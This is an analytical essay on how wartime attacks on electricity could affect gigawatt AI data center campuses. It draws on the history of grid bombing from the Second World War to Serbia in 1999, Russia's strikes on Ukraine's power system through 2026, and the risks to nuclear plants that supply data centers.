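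Chips are harder to move than data. PrivatBank left its 3,500 servers behind and rented others that Amazon already had. If each server drew half a kilowatt, the bank needed less than 2 megawatts of computing, which a large cloud company could easily supply. The Abilene campus has 1,200 megawatts and about 400,000 GPUs in about 5,600 racks. Even if trucks could remove all the racks in time, they would need a site with the same power and liquid cooling, and Abilene took about 29 months to build.

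Renting replacement computing power is hardly more promising. Amazon's Gulf customers found capacity in other cloud regions, but Abilene's work could move immediately only if about 5% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 were idle, connected and available from other owners to a competitor.

A developer could keep its own reserve of compute, but by Epoch AI's estimates a gigawatt campus costs nearly $8 billion a year before electricity. That is more than 70 times what Microsoft had committed to Ukraine's move to the cloud by June 2022. It would be cheaper to agree in advance which computing jobs stop after an attack. Other sites could stop their own training runs and use the chips to serve the lost campus's most important users, while the lost campus's training waited. The developer would still have its model, but its compute would be limited to what it had already built or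 reserved elsewhere.

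## Bombing electric power systems, from the Second World War to Serbia in 1999

An attacker can also stop a data center campus from computing by cutting off its electricity, without damaging a chip. American officers were planning attacks on electric power in the 1930s, and air forces have cut off power to whole countries since the 1950s. The attacks usually caused blackouts, but it is much less clear that they achieved the attackers' aims.

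*Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994) examines each of these campaigns up to 1991. Thomas Griffith, a US Air Force major whom Iraq had shot down and held prisoner in the Gulf War, found that planners had given four reasons for bombing power systems: to lower civilian morale, to make war more damaging for political leaders, to hamper armed forces and to slow war production. He thought only slowing war production was a sound reason, and only in a long war against a country that makes its own weapons and gets no outside help.

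### Germany and Japan, where the Allies held back

The idea of bombing electric power systems came from the Air Corps Tactical School, where American airmen developed their theory of bombing in the 1930s. The instructors taught that a modern economy depends on a few critical services, and that destroying these would break civilians' will to fight. They often used electricity as an example. In August 1941, four former instructors wrote the first American air plan for a war with Germany and made attacking the German power system their second priority, after winning control of the air. They estimated that destroying 50 power plants would remove about 40% of Germany's generating capacity.

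Electricity fell to fourth place in the next year's plan and to thirteenth on a list drawn up by a committee of analysts in early 1943. By then the Allies wanted their bombers to prepare the way for an invasion, so they favored targets whose loss would affect the German army sooner. The analysts also believed that Germany had a lot of spare generating capacity and could easily send power from one region to another. The Allies never bombed the German power system in a systematic way.

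After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged this a mistake. Its investigators found that the German grid had been operating close to its limit and could transfer much less power than the analysts had thought. They concluded that early attacks on power plants and substations would have seriously reduced war production.

Griffith accepts that attacks on Germany's power system would have reduced production but doubts that they would have ended the war sooner. In November 1943, German authorities had to cut supply by the equivalent of 8% of peak demand. Steel output fell by 20% and synthetic nitrogen by 12.5%, but Griffith finds no evidence that this affected the war, since factories could have used up their stockpiles. Large industrial firms owned 42% of Germany's generating capacity, mostly in small units at their own factories, so destroying half of the public system would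 have removed only 29% of the country's capacity.

Japan was a poorer target because it got most of its power from many small hydroelectric plants. American analysts decided against attacking them, and the Survey agreed. However, it criticized the analysts for overlooking Japan's fuel-burning plants, which had 17% of the capacity but supplied 30% of the power in the dry season.

The Survey's conclusion about Germany concerned factories, and it offered no support for using blackouts to break morale. Griffith thinks the Air Force nevertheless drew the lesson that it should bomb electric power in every war.

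### North Korea and North Vietnam

By June 1952, the Korean War was deadlocked and armistice talks had lasted almost a year. American commanders hoped to force an agreement by destroying targets that were valuable to North Korea and its allies. In four days, their aircraft destroyed 11 of North Korea's 13 main generating facilities, cutting its power supply by about 90%.

All of North Korea was dark for two weeks. Small arms workshops stopped, as did irrigation pumps and rice mills. Northeast China, which imported North Korean power, lost 23% of the electricity it needed for the year, and 30 of its 51 most important industries missed their production quotas. But North Korea got most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and China, which also sent technicians to repair the power plants. The North Koreans bought small generators and staggered factory shifts to make the most of the remaining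 power, and the war went on for more than a year.

The United States bombed electric power again in North Vietnam, and by the end of May 1967 it had destroyed 85% of the country's generating capacity. North Vietnam powered its most important users with about 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel plants, and asked foreign embassies in Hanoi to turn off their air conditioners. The CIA found that industrial output fell but the country could keep fighting. Soviet and Chinese aid, which reached $1.6 billion by 1968, replaced much of what North Vietnamese factories could no longer make. McGeorge Bundy, until recently the national security adviser, told President Lyndon Johnson that electric lights were "in no sense essential to the Communist war effort."

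Two more campaigns in 1972 removed almost 90% of capacity and put Hanoi's main power plant out of action for six months. The second, in December, reduced working capacity from 115 MW to 29 MW. Even before the December raids, all of North Vietnam had less working capacity than the roughly 150 MW that one of the eight buildings at the Abilene AI campus accounts for. A government that needs so little electricity can replace the essential part with generators. North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in January 1973, but the bombers had also hit many other targets, and Griffith considers the effect of the blackouts on its decision unclear.

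### Iraq, 1991

Iraq was a much more electrified country. It had 19 power stations with a capacity of 9,500 MW, almost twice its peak demand. On January 17, 1991, in the first hours of the campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, an American-led coalition blacked out the national grid. Griffith reports that the attacks left Iraq with less than 300 MW, a loss of about 97%. *Cyber Warfare and the Environment*, a law review article from 2001, puts the share of capacity damaged or destroyed at about 80%. The higher figure may include intact plants that could not operate because the network around them had failed. Attacks on electricity made up only about 1% of American sorties.

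Sources conflict on how long the outage lasted. The law review article says the lights stayed off for three months. Cormick reported in the Australian newspaper Green Left that a Harvard team visiting in the spring found Iraq generating about 20% of its prewar electricity. Griffith, citing the US Air Force's survey of the war, says Iraq had restored its electricity by the summer despite United Nations sanctions. In October, researchers still described the supply as erratic. Iraq probably recovered in stages, with some power within weeks or months and a usable but unreliable supply by summer. It helped that about half of Iraq's plants could meet prewar demand.

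The coalition wanted to paralyze Iraq's leaders and disrupt its air defenses. The Air Force historian Richard G. Davis, in a passage quoted by the Danish Peace Academy, writes that the air defense network had to switch to backup generators, whose uneven output can disrupt computers. The Pentagon also credited the loss of power with slowing Iraq's response to attacks. But the coalition was bombing radars and command posts at the same time, so the blackout's effect cannot be separated from the effect of those strikes.

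Griffith spent most of his captivity in Baghdad, where most of the places he was taken had no electricity. But an underground military intelligence building had lighting, heating and ventilation throughout, and a generator ran the elevator at an intelligence service prison. The people the blackout was supposed to paralyze still had power. Lost factory output also hardly mattered, because the war lasted only six weeks and Iraq could fight with its stockpiles. Iraq gave up Kuwait after a ground offensive defeated its army there.

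Civilians had no such protection. Water pumps, purification works and sewage plants run on electricity. Both of Baghdad's sewage treatment plants stopped within a week, according to notes from the Harvard team's report that the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq published. Raw sewage flowed into rivers and contaminated the water supply. In October 1991, researchers from the International Study Team concluded that bombs and looting had done only minor direct damage to water and sewage systems. The team blamed the systems' problems on erratic electricity and shortages of chlorine and spare parts, as quoted in another message in the campaign's archive.

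The head of the Red Cross delegation in Baghdad was sure that no Pentagon planner had calculated the effect on drinking water. If he was right, the planners overlooked a problem that instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School had identified in the 1930s, when they listed trouble with the water supply among the results of a hypothetical attack on New York's electricity.

Nobody knows how many Iraqis died because of the blackout. Middle East Watch, a human rights group, estimated that air raids killed about 3,000 civilians directly and that a "substantially larger number" died from indirect causes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1,000 Iraqi Civilians Died in Illegal Attacks, Rights Group Says* (1991). William Arkin of Greenpeace attributed 70,000 deaths to the lack of electricity. Beth Osborne Daponte, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, estimated that 100,000 Iraqis died of disease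 after the war, including deaths with causes other than the blackout.

Griffith thinks the high figures far exceed the number of deaths that the power cuts caused. He objects that they ignore the return of electricity by summer and rely on a survey of about 9,000 households instead of hospital records. But a household survey can find deaths that failing hospitals never recorded. He also calculates that 70,000 deaths would be 388 for every 100,000 Iraqis, "almost 20 times" the rate at which dysentery and typhoid killed people in Japanese cities in 1944. His own figures for Japan add up to 35 per 100,000, which makes the ratio about 11. The comparison is weak in any case because it covers only two diseases.

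His doubts about attribution are more convincing. After the war, the government crushed uprisings in several regions, destroying homes and city centers. A 1994 article published by the physicians' group IPPNW describes how sanctions also slowed repairs to electrical, water and health services. The blackout, the uprisings and the sanctions made one another worse, and no survey could cleanly divide the deaths among them. The war's indirect effects still probably killed many more civilians than the bombs did, and the loss of electricity was one of the main ways those effects spread.

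### Serbia, 1999

NATO began bombing Serbia on March 24, 1999, to make President Slobodan Milosevic accept an agreement on Kosovo. His forces were driving out the province's ethnic Albanian majority. NATO did not attack the power system for almost six weeks, partly because France opposed lasting damage to Belgrade's electricity supply. On the night of May 2, American aircraft dropped bombs filled with carbon filaments and cut off power to about 70% of the country.

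High-voltage equipment often has bare metal parts insulated only by air. Carbon filaments conduct electricity, so when they fall across this equipment, they can cause a short circuit, in which current flows between parts that should be separate or into the ground. Automatic switches detect the surge and disconnect the equipment before it burns out. These protective disconnections cause most of the blackout, and the power stays off until crews have cleared the filaments, because otherwise the equipment would short-circuit again.

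The US Navy discovered the effect of filaments on power lines by accident while looking for a way to confuse radars, according to The Irish Times' *Filament bombs are `psychological' weapons*. The Navy used an early version of the filament bomb against Iraq in 1991. Slate's *A Bomb That Drops Spools of Wire?* explains that the United States chooses such weapons when it wants to limit long-term damage to civilian services.

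The damage in Serbia was short-lived. RFE/RL reported soon after the first attack that most of the country had power again and that engineers had found little material damage. The power company gave priority to hospitals, waterworks and bakeries. Workers needed about 15 hours to restart the equipment after the first attack and about four hours after another on May 8.

In late May, NATO turned to explosives. *The Conflict over Kosovo*, a RAND study (Hosmer, 2001), lists nine major generating facilities and a number of transmission towers among the targets that NATO destroyed or damaged. The attacks of May 22 reportedly cut off about 70% of Serbia's power. More attacks followed, and on May 28 Democracy Now! reported a new blackout across most of Belgrade and large parts of the country. By the beginning of June, Belgrade was getting only about 6% of its normal power supply, and most of the city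 had no running water because the pumps had stopped.

In *NATO waging war of deprivation*, Varadarajan (1999) reported from Belgrade that many neighborhoods had been without water for two days and that bread was scarce because most bakeries used electric ovens. Hospital patients suffered even though hospitals had priority. Many people were angry at NATO, but over the following days weariness seems to have mattered more than anger. Hosmer describes growing public support for any settlement that would stop the bombing.

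The Serbian army in Kosovo did not depend on Belgrade's electricity. Hosmer finds that its troops, tanks and artillery survived the war largely intact and could carry out most of their missions. Industry did badly, and one Belgrade economist estimated that the air attacks had put 600,000 people out of work. NATO was also bombing factories, refineries and bridges, so the lack of power caused only part of those job losses. On June 3, Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

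### Why did Milosevic give in?

Hosmer explains Milosevic's decision to accept NATO's terms more by what he expected than by what had already happened. The bombing had worn down the public enough that Milosevic could make concessions that might have driven him from office in March. Damage to electricity, bridges, communications and industry led his closest associates to press for peace. After Russia backed NATO's terms on June 2, Milosevic concluded that NATO would destroy everything that was left if he refused. Hosmer thinks Milosevic feared that Serbs would not forgive him for a national power cut that lasted into the winter.

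Much of the evidence for this comes from statements by Milosevic and other Serbian officials. Milosevic had an obvious reason to say that the alternative to giving up Kosovo was annihilation. The political scientist Barry Posen thinks Milosevic was trying to split NATO, and settled on better terms than NATO's original ones once he saw that it would stay united, according to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center. The two explanations are hard to tell apart by timing, because the blackouts got worse in the same weeks that Milosevic lost hope of dividing NATO or keeping Russia's support.

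The timing of the other campaigns is no more conclusive.

| Campaign | Power lost | Time from first major blackout to settlement | What else happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea, 1952 | about 90% | 13 months | Bombing of other targets; Stalin's death |
| North Vietnam, 1967 | about 85% | over 5 years | Long ground war in the South |
| North Vietnam, 1972 | almost 90% | about 7 months | Bombing of other targets; long peace talks |
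| Iraq, 1991 | 80% to 97% | 6 weeks | Ground offensive |
| Serbia, 1999 | at least 70% at times | 1 month | Bombing of other targets; loss of Russian support |

Robert Pape, a political scientist whose work Griffith cites, had argued in 1992 that bombing rarely coerces a government by hurting its civilians. Pape describes a government's choice with the formula *R* = *B* × *p*(*B*) − *C* × *p*(*C*). *B* is what the government gains if its resistance succeeds, *C* is what it loses by resisting, and *p*(*B*) and *p*(*C*) are their probabilities. The government gives in when *R* falls below zero. Blackouts raise *C* by hurting civilians, an approach Pape calls punishment. He thinks this seldom works, because governments at war usually care a great deal about what they are fighting for and modern nations will put up with a lot of suffering. The alternative, denial, lowers *p*(*B*) by convincing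 the enemy that its military strategy will fail.

Griffith reaches much the same conclusion as Pape about electricity. He adds that leaders have their own generators, that backing down can be more dangerous for them politically than fighting on, and that harming civilians damages the attacker's reputation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because Griffith thanks Pape for his help in *Attacking Electrical Power* (1994), a shorter version of the study.

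Believers in air power reply that governments bomb too timidly. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran NATO's air war, said he would have "turned the lights out" in Belgrade on the first night, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War*. He told Hosmer that an intense campaign would have taken three to four weeks instead of eleven. Haulman (2015), in *The U.S. Air Force in the Air War Over Serbia, 1999*, calls Kosovo the first victory won by an air campaign without ground forces. Lambeth (2010) includes it in a series of air power successes with Bosnia, Afghanistan and Iraq. These wars are good evidence that air power can help defeat an enemy, but they provide little evidence about blackouts in particular, since most of the bombs fell on other targets.

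Hosmer doubts Short's argument for blacking out Belgrade early. The coalition cut Baghdad's electricity on the first night of the Gulf War, yet Iraq held out until the ground offensive. An early blackout in Belgrade might not have changed Russia's position any sooner, and it might even have hardened Serbian resistance, because people who had already lost their electricity would have had less to fear from further raids.

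Pape's formula is consistent with much of what both sides argue. Suppose keeping Kosovo was worth 100 to Milosevic, in arbitrary units. If he thought he had a 50% chance of succeeding, the harm from the bombing had to exceed 50 to change his mind. If the chance fell to 10%, harm of just over 10 would be enough. The same blackout could therefore have failed in March and worked in June. On this reading, cutting the power probably helped to end the war, but only because Milosevic had run out of ways to win it.

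### From a national grid to a single campus

An AI campus is much more vulnerable to a blackout than an army is. Armies and governments got through these campaigns because they needed little electricity and had priority for it. A campus the size of the one in Abilene needs 1,200 MW, four times what was left in all of Iraq after the bombing. In a national power shortage, a government would struggle to justify supplying the campus while hospitals and waterworks went without. The campus would probably be among the first customers cut off, which would free a lot of power for everyone else.

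A campus with enough gas generators of its own, however, could keep computing through a national blackout, as German factories could have kept working, provided the gas kept flowing. But Germany's private generators were small and scattered across many factories, whereas a gigawatt plant would sit beside the campus it supplies, so an attacker that can hit one can probably hit the other. Smaller backup generators might keep the cooling pumps and network running, but they could not replace the main supply.

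The length of the outage matters as much as its size. Epoch AI's cost model implies that an outage at a gigawatt campus would waste roughly $900,000 an hour, so a 15-hour blackout like the first one in Serbia would waste about $14 million. Repeated blackouts would add to the loss, and damage like that of late May 1999 could stop the campus for months if the owner had to wait for new transformers.

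Griffith's exception for war production may also apply, since a data center campus is in effect a factory for AI models and answers. In a long contest, an enemy could delay new models by cutting the power, though the developer would keep its finished ones, as Germany would have kept its stockpiled steel. North Korea and North Vietnam replaced lost production with imports from their allies, but an AI developer would struggle to rent enough compute abroad to replace what it lost.

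The civilian suffering caused by the bombing of Iraq's grid did much to discredit that bombing. Fear of a similar reaction might restrain an attacker less if the target were equipment that serves only a data center campus, because nearby towns would still have running water. If the campus shared substations or power plants with the public, attacking them could still harm its neighbors.

Cutting power to one company's data centers looks even less likely to coerce a government than blacking out its cities. Governments have endured the loss of most of their country's electricity for months or years, and one company's losses would hurt them far less. The company might want to settle quickly, but it could not grant an enemy's political demands. If the aim is to stop a rival's AI project, as in MAIM, cutting the power is closer to what Pape calls denial. Serbia offers some support for the idea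 that the threat of worse damage can matter more than the damage itself. But Milosevic faced an alliance that he could not hurt in return, whereas the United States and China could each respond to an attack on a data center campus by attacking one of the other's.

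## Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid since 2022

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system for more than four years, whereas NATO attacked Serbia's for about a month. Ukraine's national grid still works, but it can no longer supply everyone at once. A data center on such a grid could lose power for much of the day even if no weapon landed near it.

### Substations, 2022–23

*The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) dates the start of the missile campaign to October 10, 2022. Russia first concentrated on high-voltage substations, which connect power plants to cities. In *Lessons from last winter*, Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann (2026) think Russia wanted to disrupt the grid without destroying it, so that it could restore power quickly after occupying the country.

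At their worst, the outages affected 30% to 40% of Ukraine, and Kyiv lost power for four to eight hours a day, according to *战火中遭受重创的乌克兰能源设施及其教训* (Wang, 2026). Repair crews worked around the clock, often with mobile transformers and temporary fixes. The strikes also caused the only complete national blackout in Ukraine's history, according to *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news site Censor.net. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of the state grid operator Ukrenergo, told the site that Russia launched 400 Shahed drones at energy facilities over that whole heating season, compared with 400 in a night by late 2025.

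Before the invasion, Ukraine had about 38 GW of dispatchable capacity, meaning power plants whose output operators can raise on demand. It lost 19 GW in the first year of the war, according to the IEA's *Ukraine’s Energy Security* (2025). That figure includes plants that Russia captured, so it overstates what the strikes destroyed.

### Power plants, 2024

In March 2024 Russia shifted its attacks to thermal and hydroelectric plants. By the end of August, UN human rights monitors had counted nine waves of attacks, which together killed at least 18 civilians, Global Rift reports. The monitors found that Ukraine had lost about 9 GW of capacity, half of what it needs in winter. Some cities had blackouts of 12 hours or more a day even in summer.

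The IEA puts Ukraine's remaining dispatchable capacity after these attacks at 12 GW. Ukraine restored 3 GW before winter, but the IEA still warned of a shortage of up to 6 GW if demand reached 18.5 GW. Mild weather kept peak demand to 16.5 GW. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs Ukraine's Energy Research Center, told Censor.net that the country got through the winter with almost no power cuts and that "almost everyone relaxed".

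### Gas, heating and local networks, 2025–26

Early in 2025, Russian attacks cut Ukraine's gas production by 40%. Ukraine restored all of it over the spring and summer, but on October 3 and 4 another attack stopped almost 60% of production. Gas matters to the grid because gas-fired plants can adjust their output quickly. Russia also struck heating plants and the smaller substations of regional power companies.

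Ukraine's Energy Ministry counted 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones, according to the IEA's *Energy System Resilience*. The missile and drone totals probably include most of those Russia fired at Ukraine that year, whatever the target. Households went without power for 1,951 hours, or 22% of the year.

The following January was very cold. Demand reached 18 GW while the system could supply only about 11 GW, and parts of Kyiv lost power for 17 hours or more a day. Stubbe and colleagues found that outages averaged almost 12 hours across the surveyed regions on February 8, then fell below two hours by early March.

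### The system in December 2026

The government had aimed to restore 6 GW before the next heating season, according to DiXi Group's *Summer Electricity Outlook 2026*. In October, President Donald Trump announced an "energy ceasefire", but Zelensky counted 76 Russian strikes on energy facilities the following week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. One attack that month significantly damaged 26 sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. Russia made more than 40 further strikes in the first three days of December, according to Ukrinform's *Лише за три дні зими РФ завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці* (2026).

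By late November, outages in some regions lasted up to 16 hours a day, according to LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки* (2026). Vivdych's *Fix it, get hit again* (2026) reports that Ukrenergo extended round-the-clock outage schedules to most regions on December 4. These schedules rotate outages among customers, so most still have power for part of the day.

DiXi Group, a Ukrainian research organization, expects Ukraine's electricity shortage to last until the end of March 2027 even without major new strikes, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026). DiXi forecasts a gap of up to 6.7 GW at peak hours and expects 11% to 12% of demand to go unmet over the season. Experts cited by Barbu (2026), in *Росія намагається роз'єднати енергосистему України*, expect a gap of 2.57 to 6 GW. Barbu also reports that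 Russia is now trying to separate regions of the grid from one another, which would leave some short of power even when others have enough.

### Why power plants take longer to replace

Engineers can often repair a substation with equipment they already have, and reroute power in the meantime. Kudrytskyi told Interfax-Ukraine (*Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity*, 2025) that Ukrenergo had 160 to 180 large transformers, which could carry two or three times the country's consumption. Stubbe and colleagues report that crews often repaired transmission equipment within hours or days.

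A power plant's boilers, turbines and generators are much harder to keep in reserve, and buyers can wait five years for a new gas turbine. The plant's size also makes it hard to protect. Serhii Sukhomlyn, who heads Ukraine's State Agency for Restoration, estimated that enclosing one large thermal plant would take about five years and require a structure like the one over the Chornobyl reactor.

Plants rebuilt in place can also be attacked again. Russia destroyed the Trypilska thermal plant in spring 2024, Ukraine rebuilt it, and 19 drones severely damaged it in September 2025. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, spent almost 10 billion hryvnias (roughly $230 million) repairing its thermal plants between 2022 and 2024.

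### Spare parts and imported power

Ukrenergo keeps two to three times the standard reserve of high-voltage equipment, according to Ukrainian News. Foreign governments and lenders have helped pay for spares and supplied equipment. Donated transformers don't always fit, and the IEA found that differences between designs considerably lengthened repairs because each site could need its own specifications. More than 300 energy workers have died since 2022, some of them during repairs, and Ukraine's energy minister says Russia deliberately strikes repair crews.

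Ukraine joined the European grid in March 2022, three weeks into the war, and since December 2024 it has been able to import at least 2.1 GW in winter. In the winter of 2025–26, imports averaged only 775 MW until January 17 despite a severe shortage, partly because a legal limit on wholesale prices made it unattractive to sell power to Ukraine. After the regulator raised the limit, imports rose above 1,700 MW, according to Stubbe and colleagues. Imports help the west of the country more than the east, because the lines between the two regions can't carry enough power.

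### How well physical protection has worked

Ukraine uses three levels of physical protection. Level 1 consists of sandbags and other barriers against flying fragments. Level 2 is a reinforced-concrete shelter around a large transformer, built to withstand drones. Level 3 is a much larger or underground structure meant to survive a direct missile hit. The IEA reports that levels 1 and 2 reduced damage from indirect hits by about half in tests.

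Level 2 protection has the best record in combat. Kharchenko said that Russia had destroyed one of 74 sheltered transformers by mid-October 2025, and called this 98% effectiveness (Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025)). That figure is the share of sheltered transformers that were not destroyed, including some that Russia did not hit, so it does not show what share of attacks the shelters stopped. A parliamentary commission's figures for that month add up to 74 only if they include five transformers that workers were still connecting.

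Still, the shelters work. One site's defenses took 13 hits in a single attack and kept functioning. The commission recorded only one case of a missile breaking through, and it had little reason to flatter the program, since it accused the restoration agency of paying three to four times the market price for shelters. In January 2026, Sukhomlyn said that strikes on his agency's sites had not destroyed a single transformer, according to NV's *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the commission's report, which lists a destroyed transformer at one of them.

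A level 2 shelter costs Ukrenergo about 120 million hryvnias, or $2.8 million. Twenty would cost $56 million, less than 0.2% of the price of the Abilene campus, although American construction costs would be higher. Shelters like these can't enclose a data center's outdoor cooling equipment.

Level 3 has failed so far. The restoration agency signed 22 contracts worth 98 billion hryvnias (about $2.3 billion), but the government halted most of the work in 2024, and builders had finished no structures by October 2025. Ukrenergo, however, finished moving its first substation underground in 2026, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*.

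Concrete protection can't replace air defense, especially for power plants. The Kennan Institute credits both with helping to keep the grid running at the end of 2024.

### Small generators and planned outages

Russia has damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralized generating capacity but only 7% of its small, dispersed capacity, according to the IEA. Small generators are harder to find, and many are not worth an expensive missile. They can keep essential services going. On January 14, 2026, a water utility in Mykolaiv ran its pumps through a 12-hour blackout with solar panels and a 205-kilowatt-hour battery.

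Small generators have not closed the national gap in power supply. Stubbe and colleagues note that many of them supply only their owners and never feed the grid. According to Bondarenko's *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* (2026), a former head of Ukrenergo said in November 2026 that the program to build new generation had effectively failed.

Ukrenergo deals with the rest of the gap by cutting customers' power. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls and power plants may disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage and can black out a whole country. Planned outages prevent this by reducing demand first. Ukraine also needs less electricity than before the war, partly because Russian attacks have destroyed factories or forced them to close.

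### The arrest warrants

In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over the first winter's strikes. On March 5 it named Sergei Kobylash, the commander of Russia's Long-Range Aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, then commander of the Black Sea Fleet. On June 25 it added Sergei Shoigu, the former defense minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff.

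All four face the same three charges, Global Rift reports. Two are war crimes: directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm to civilians. The third is inhumane acts, a crime against humanity. The second charge matters for dual-use sites, because attacking a substation that also supplies an army can still be a crime if it does far too much harm to civilians.

The International Criminal Court's arrest warrants have not visibly restrained Russia, which began its 2024 campaign against power plants 17 days after the court issued the first two. The court has no police force, and Russia does not accept its authority.

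### What rationing would do to an AI campus

Ukraine's power shortage in January 2026 gives an idea of what would happen to a gigawatt AI campus, though Ukraine has none. A campus like the one in Abilene needs 1.2 GW.

| Ukraine's power system, January 2026 | Size | A 1.2 GW campus as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak demand | 18 GW | 6.7% |
| Available capacity | about 11 GW | 11% |
| Guaranteed winter import capacity | 2.1 GW | 57% |

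If Ukrenergo had divided 11 GW equally among customers who wanted 18 GW, each would have gone without power for 39% of the day, or 9.3 hours. If it had also kept a 1.2 GW data center campus running nonstop, only 9.8 GW would have been left for everyone else, and their outages would have lasted 10.9 hours a day, 1.6 hours longer. The real effect would depend on how demand varied over the day and which customers were exempt from outages.

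A government would therefore have a strong reason to switch the campus off. DTEK says its 200 MW group of batteries can supply the equivalent of 600,000 homes. At that rate, the campus's 1.2 GW would supply 3.6 million homes. The batteries hold 400 megawatt-hours, as much energy as the campus would use in 20 minutes.

Even if the campus had only the outages that Ukrainian households had in 2025, it would waste about $1.8 billion a year at Epoch AI's estimated costs. But the developer would know the outage schedule, so it could save a checkpoint before each outage and lose little training progress. It might also negotiate a partial supply to keep some inference running while training was paused.

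A data center campus with its own gas plant might still lose power. Fuel can run short when an enemy attacks gas production, as Russia has in Ukraine, and a government might order the plant to supply the public instead. The government could exempt a campus it considered vital to the war, but this would strengthen an enemy's argument that the campus was a military objective.

Rationing on this scale is much less likely in the United States. The Texas grid's peak demand exceeds 85 GW, so Abilene accounts for about 1.4% of it. To cause a shortage as severe as Ukraine's, an attacker would have to remove roughly 33 GW of the supply needed at that peak, almost three times what Ukraine had left in January 2026.

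## Nuclear power plants that supply data centers as targets in war

Nuclear power appeals to data center developers because a reactor runs around the clock and needs new fuel only every year and a half or so. An enemy can't stop it by cutting a gas pipeline. But the fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so an attack that stops the cooling could spread radioactive material over the surrounding area.

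### Co-location and contracts over the grid

Under most contracts between technology companies and nuclear plants, the plant feeds the regional grid, the company pays for the output, and its data centers draw power from the grid elsewhere. Co-location, where the data center sits beside the plant, is less common, and it is the only arrangement in which a single attack could hit both.

| Plant | Buyer | Arrangement | Status in late 2026 |
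| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Amazon | Co-location | Plant and data center operating |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | Microsoft | Contract over the grid | Restart due in 2027 |
| Clinton, Illinois | Meta | Contract over the grid | Plant operating; contract starts in June 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | Google | Contract over the grid | Restart planned for 2029 |

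Amazon bought a data center campus beside the 2.5 GW Susquehanna plant in 2024. Federal regulators then refused to let the plant's main owner, Talen Energy, increase the power it supplied directly to the site. In June 2025 the two companies agreed that Talen would supply up to 1,920 MW through the grid. This changed who pays for transmission but left the data center next to the reactors.

The Crane Clean Energy Center, the reactor intended to supply Microsoft, is a separate unit from the Three Mile Island reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Its owner, Constellation, aims to generate power there before the end of 2027, according to *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026). The US government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart Crane, Duane Arnold and Palisades, a plant in Michigan. As of mid-October, no commercial reactor was known to have generated electricity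 again after starting decommissioning, according to *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (ABC News, 2026).

If an attack shut down Crane, Microsoft's data centers would keep running on power from other plants. Crane's output of about 835 MW is only around 0.5% of peak demand on the regional grid.

In January 2026 Meta announced contracts for up to 6.6 GW of nuclear power by 2035, mostly from existing plants and from reactors that two start-ups have yet to build. The developer Fermi America has proposed four large reactors on an AI campus near Amarillo, Texas, but its schedule puts the first in the 2030s.

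### Heat after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods stop this within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and go on releasing heat as they decay. A standard approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives this decay heat as

*P* = 0.066 × *P*₀ × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

where *P*₀ is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown, *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds it had been running. Take a reactor that has run for a year at 3,000 MW of heat, which yields about 1,000 MW of electricity. One hour after shutdown, the first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. The difference, times 0.066, is 1.1% of full power, or 32 MW.

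| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One second | 6.4% | about 190 MW |
| One hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| One day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| One month | 0.14% | 4 MW |
| Four years | 0.007% | 0.2 MW |

The formula is rough, but it shows why the first days after shutdown matter most. After one day, the 14 MW of decay heat can boil away more than 500 tonnes of water a day, compared with about 8 tonnes a day after four years.

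If nobody replaces the cooling water, the fuel overheats and eventually melts. This happened at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, after an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. The three reactors that had been running melted down within days.

A containment building would not have kept that fuel cool. It is a thick concrete shell, usually lined with steel, built mainly to hold in steam and radioactive gas if a pipe breaks inside. Designers also allow for earthquakes and storms, and in newer plants for the crash of a large aircraft, but not normally for repeated military attack. The pumps that cool the fuel need water to carry the heat away and electricity, usually from the grid, with diesel generators as backup.

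Spent fuel also needs cooling, so operators keep it under water for years after removing it from the reactor. In many plants the pool is outside the containment building. Older fuel gives off much less heat, so a pool that loses cooling usually takes days or longer to boil.

### Zaporizhzhia

Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, is Europe's largest nuclear plant. Its six reactors, each about the size of the one in the example, have a combined capacity of 5.7 GW. Russian forces captured the plant on March 4, 2022, and it has not supplied power to Ukraine since that September. Russia therefore took this capacity from Ukraine's grid without destroying a reactor.

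The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept inspectors at the plant since September 2022. Its governing board has repeatedly called on Russia to withdraw its personnel from the plant, but Russia has not done so (IAEA, 2025).

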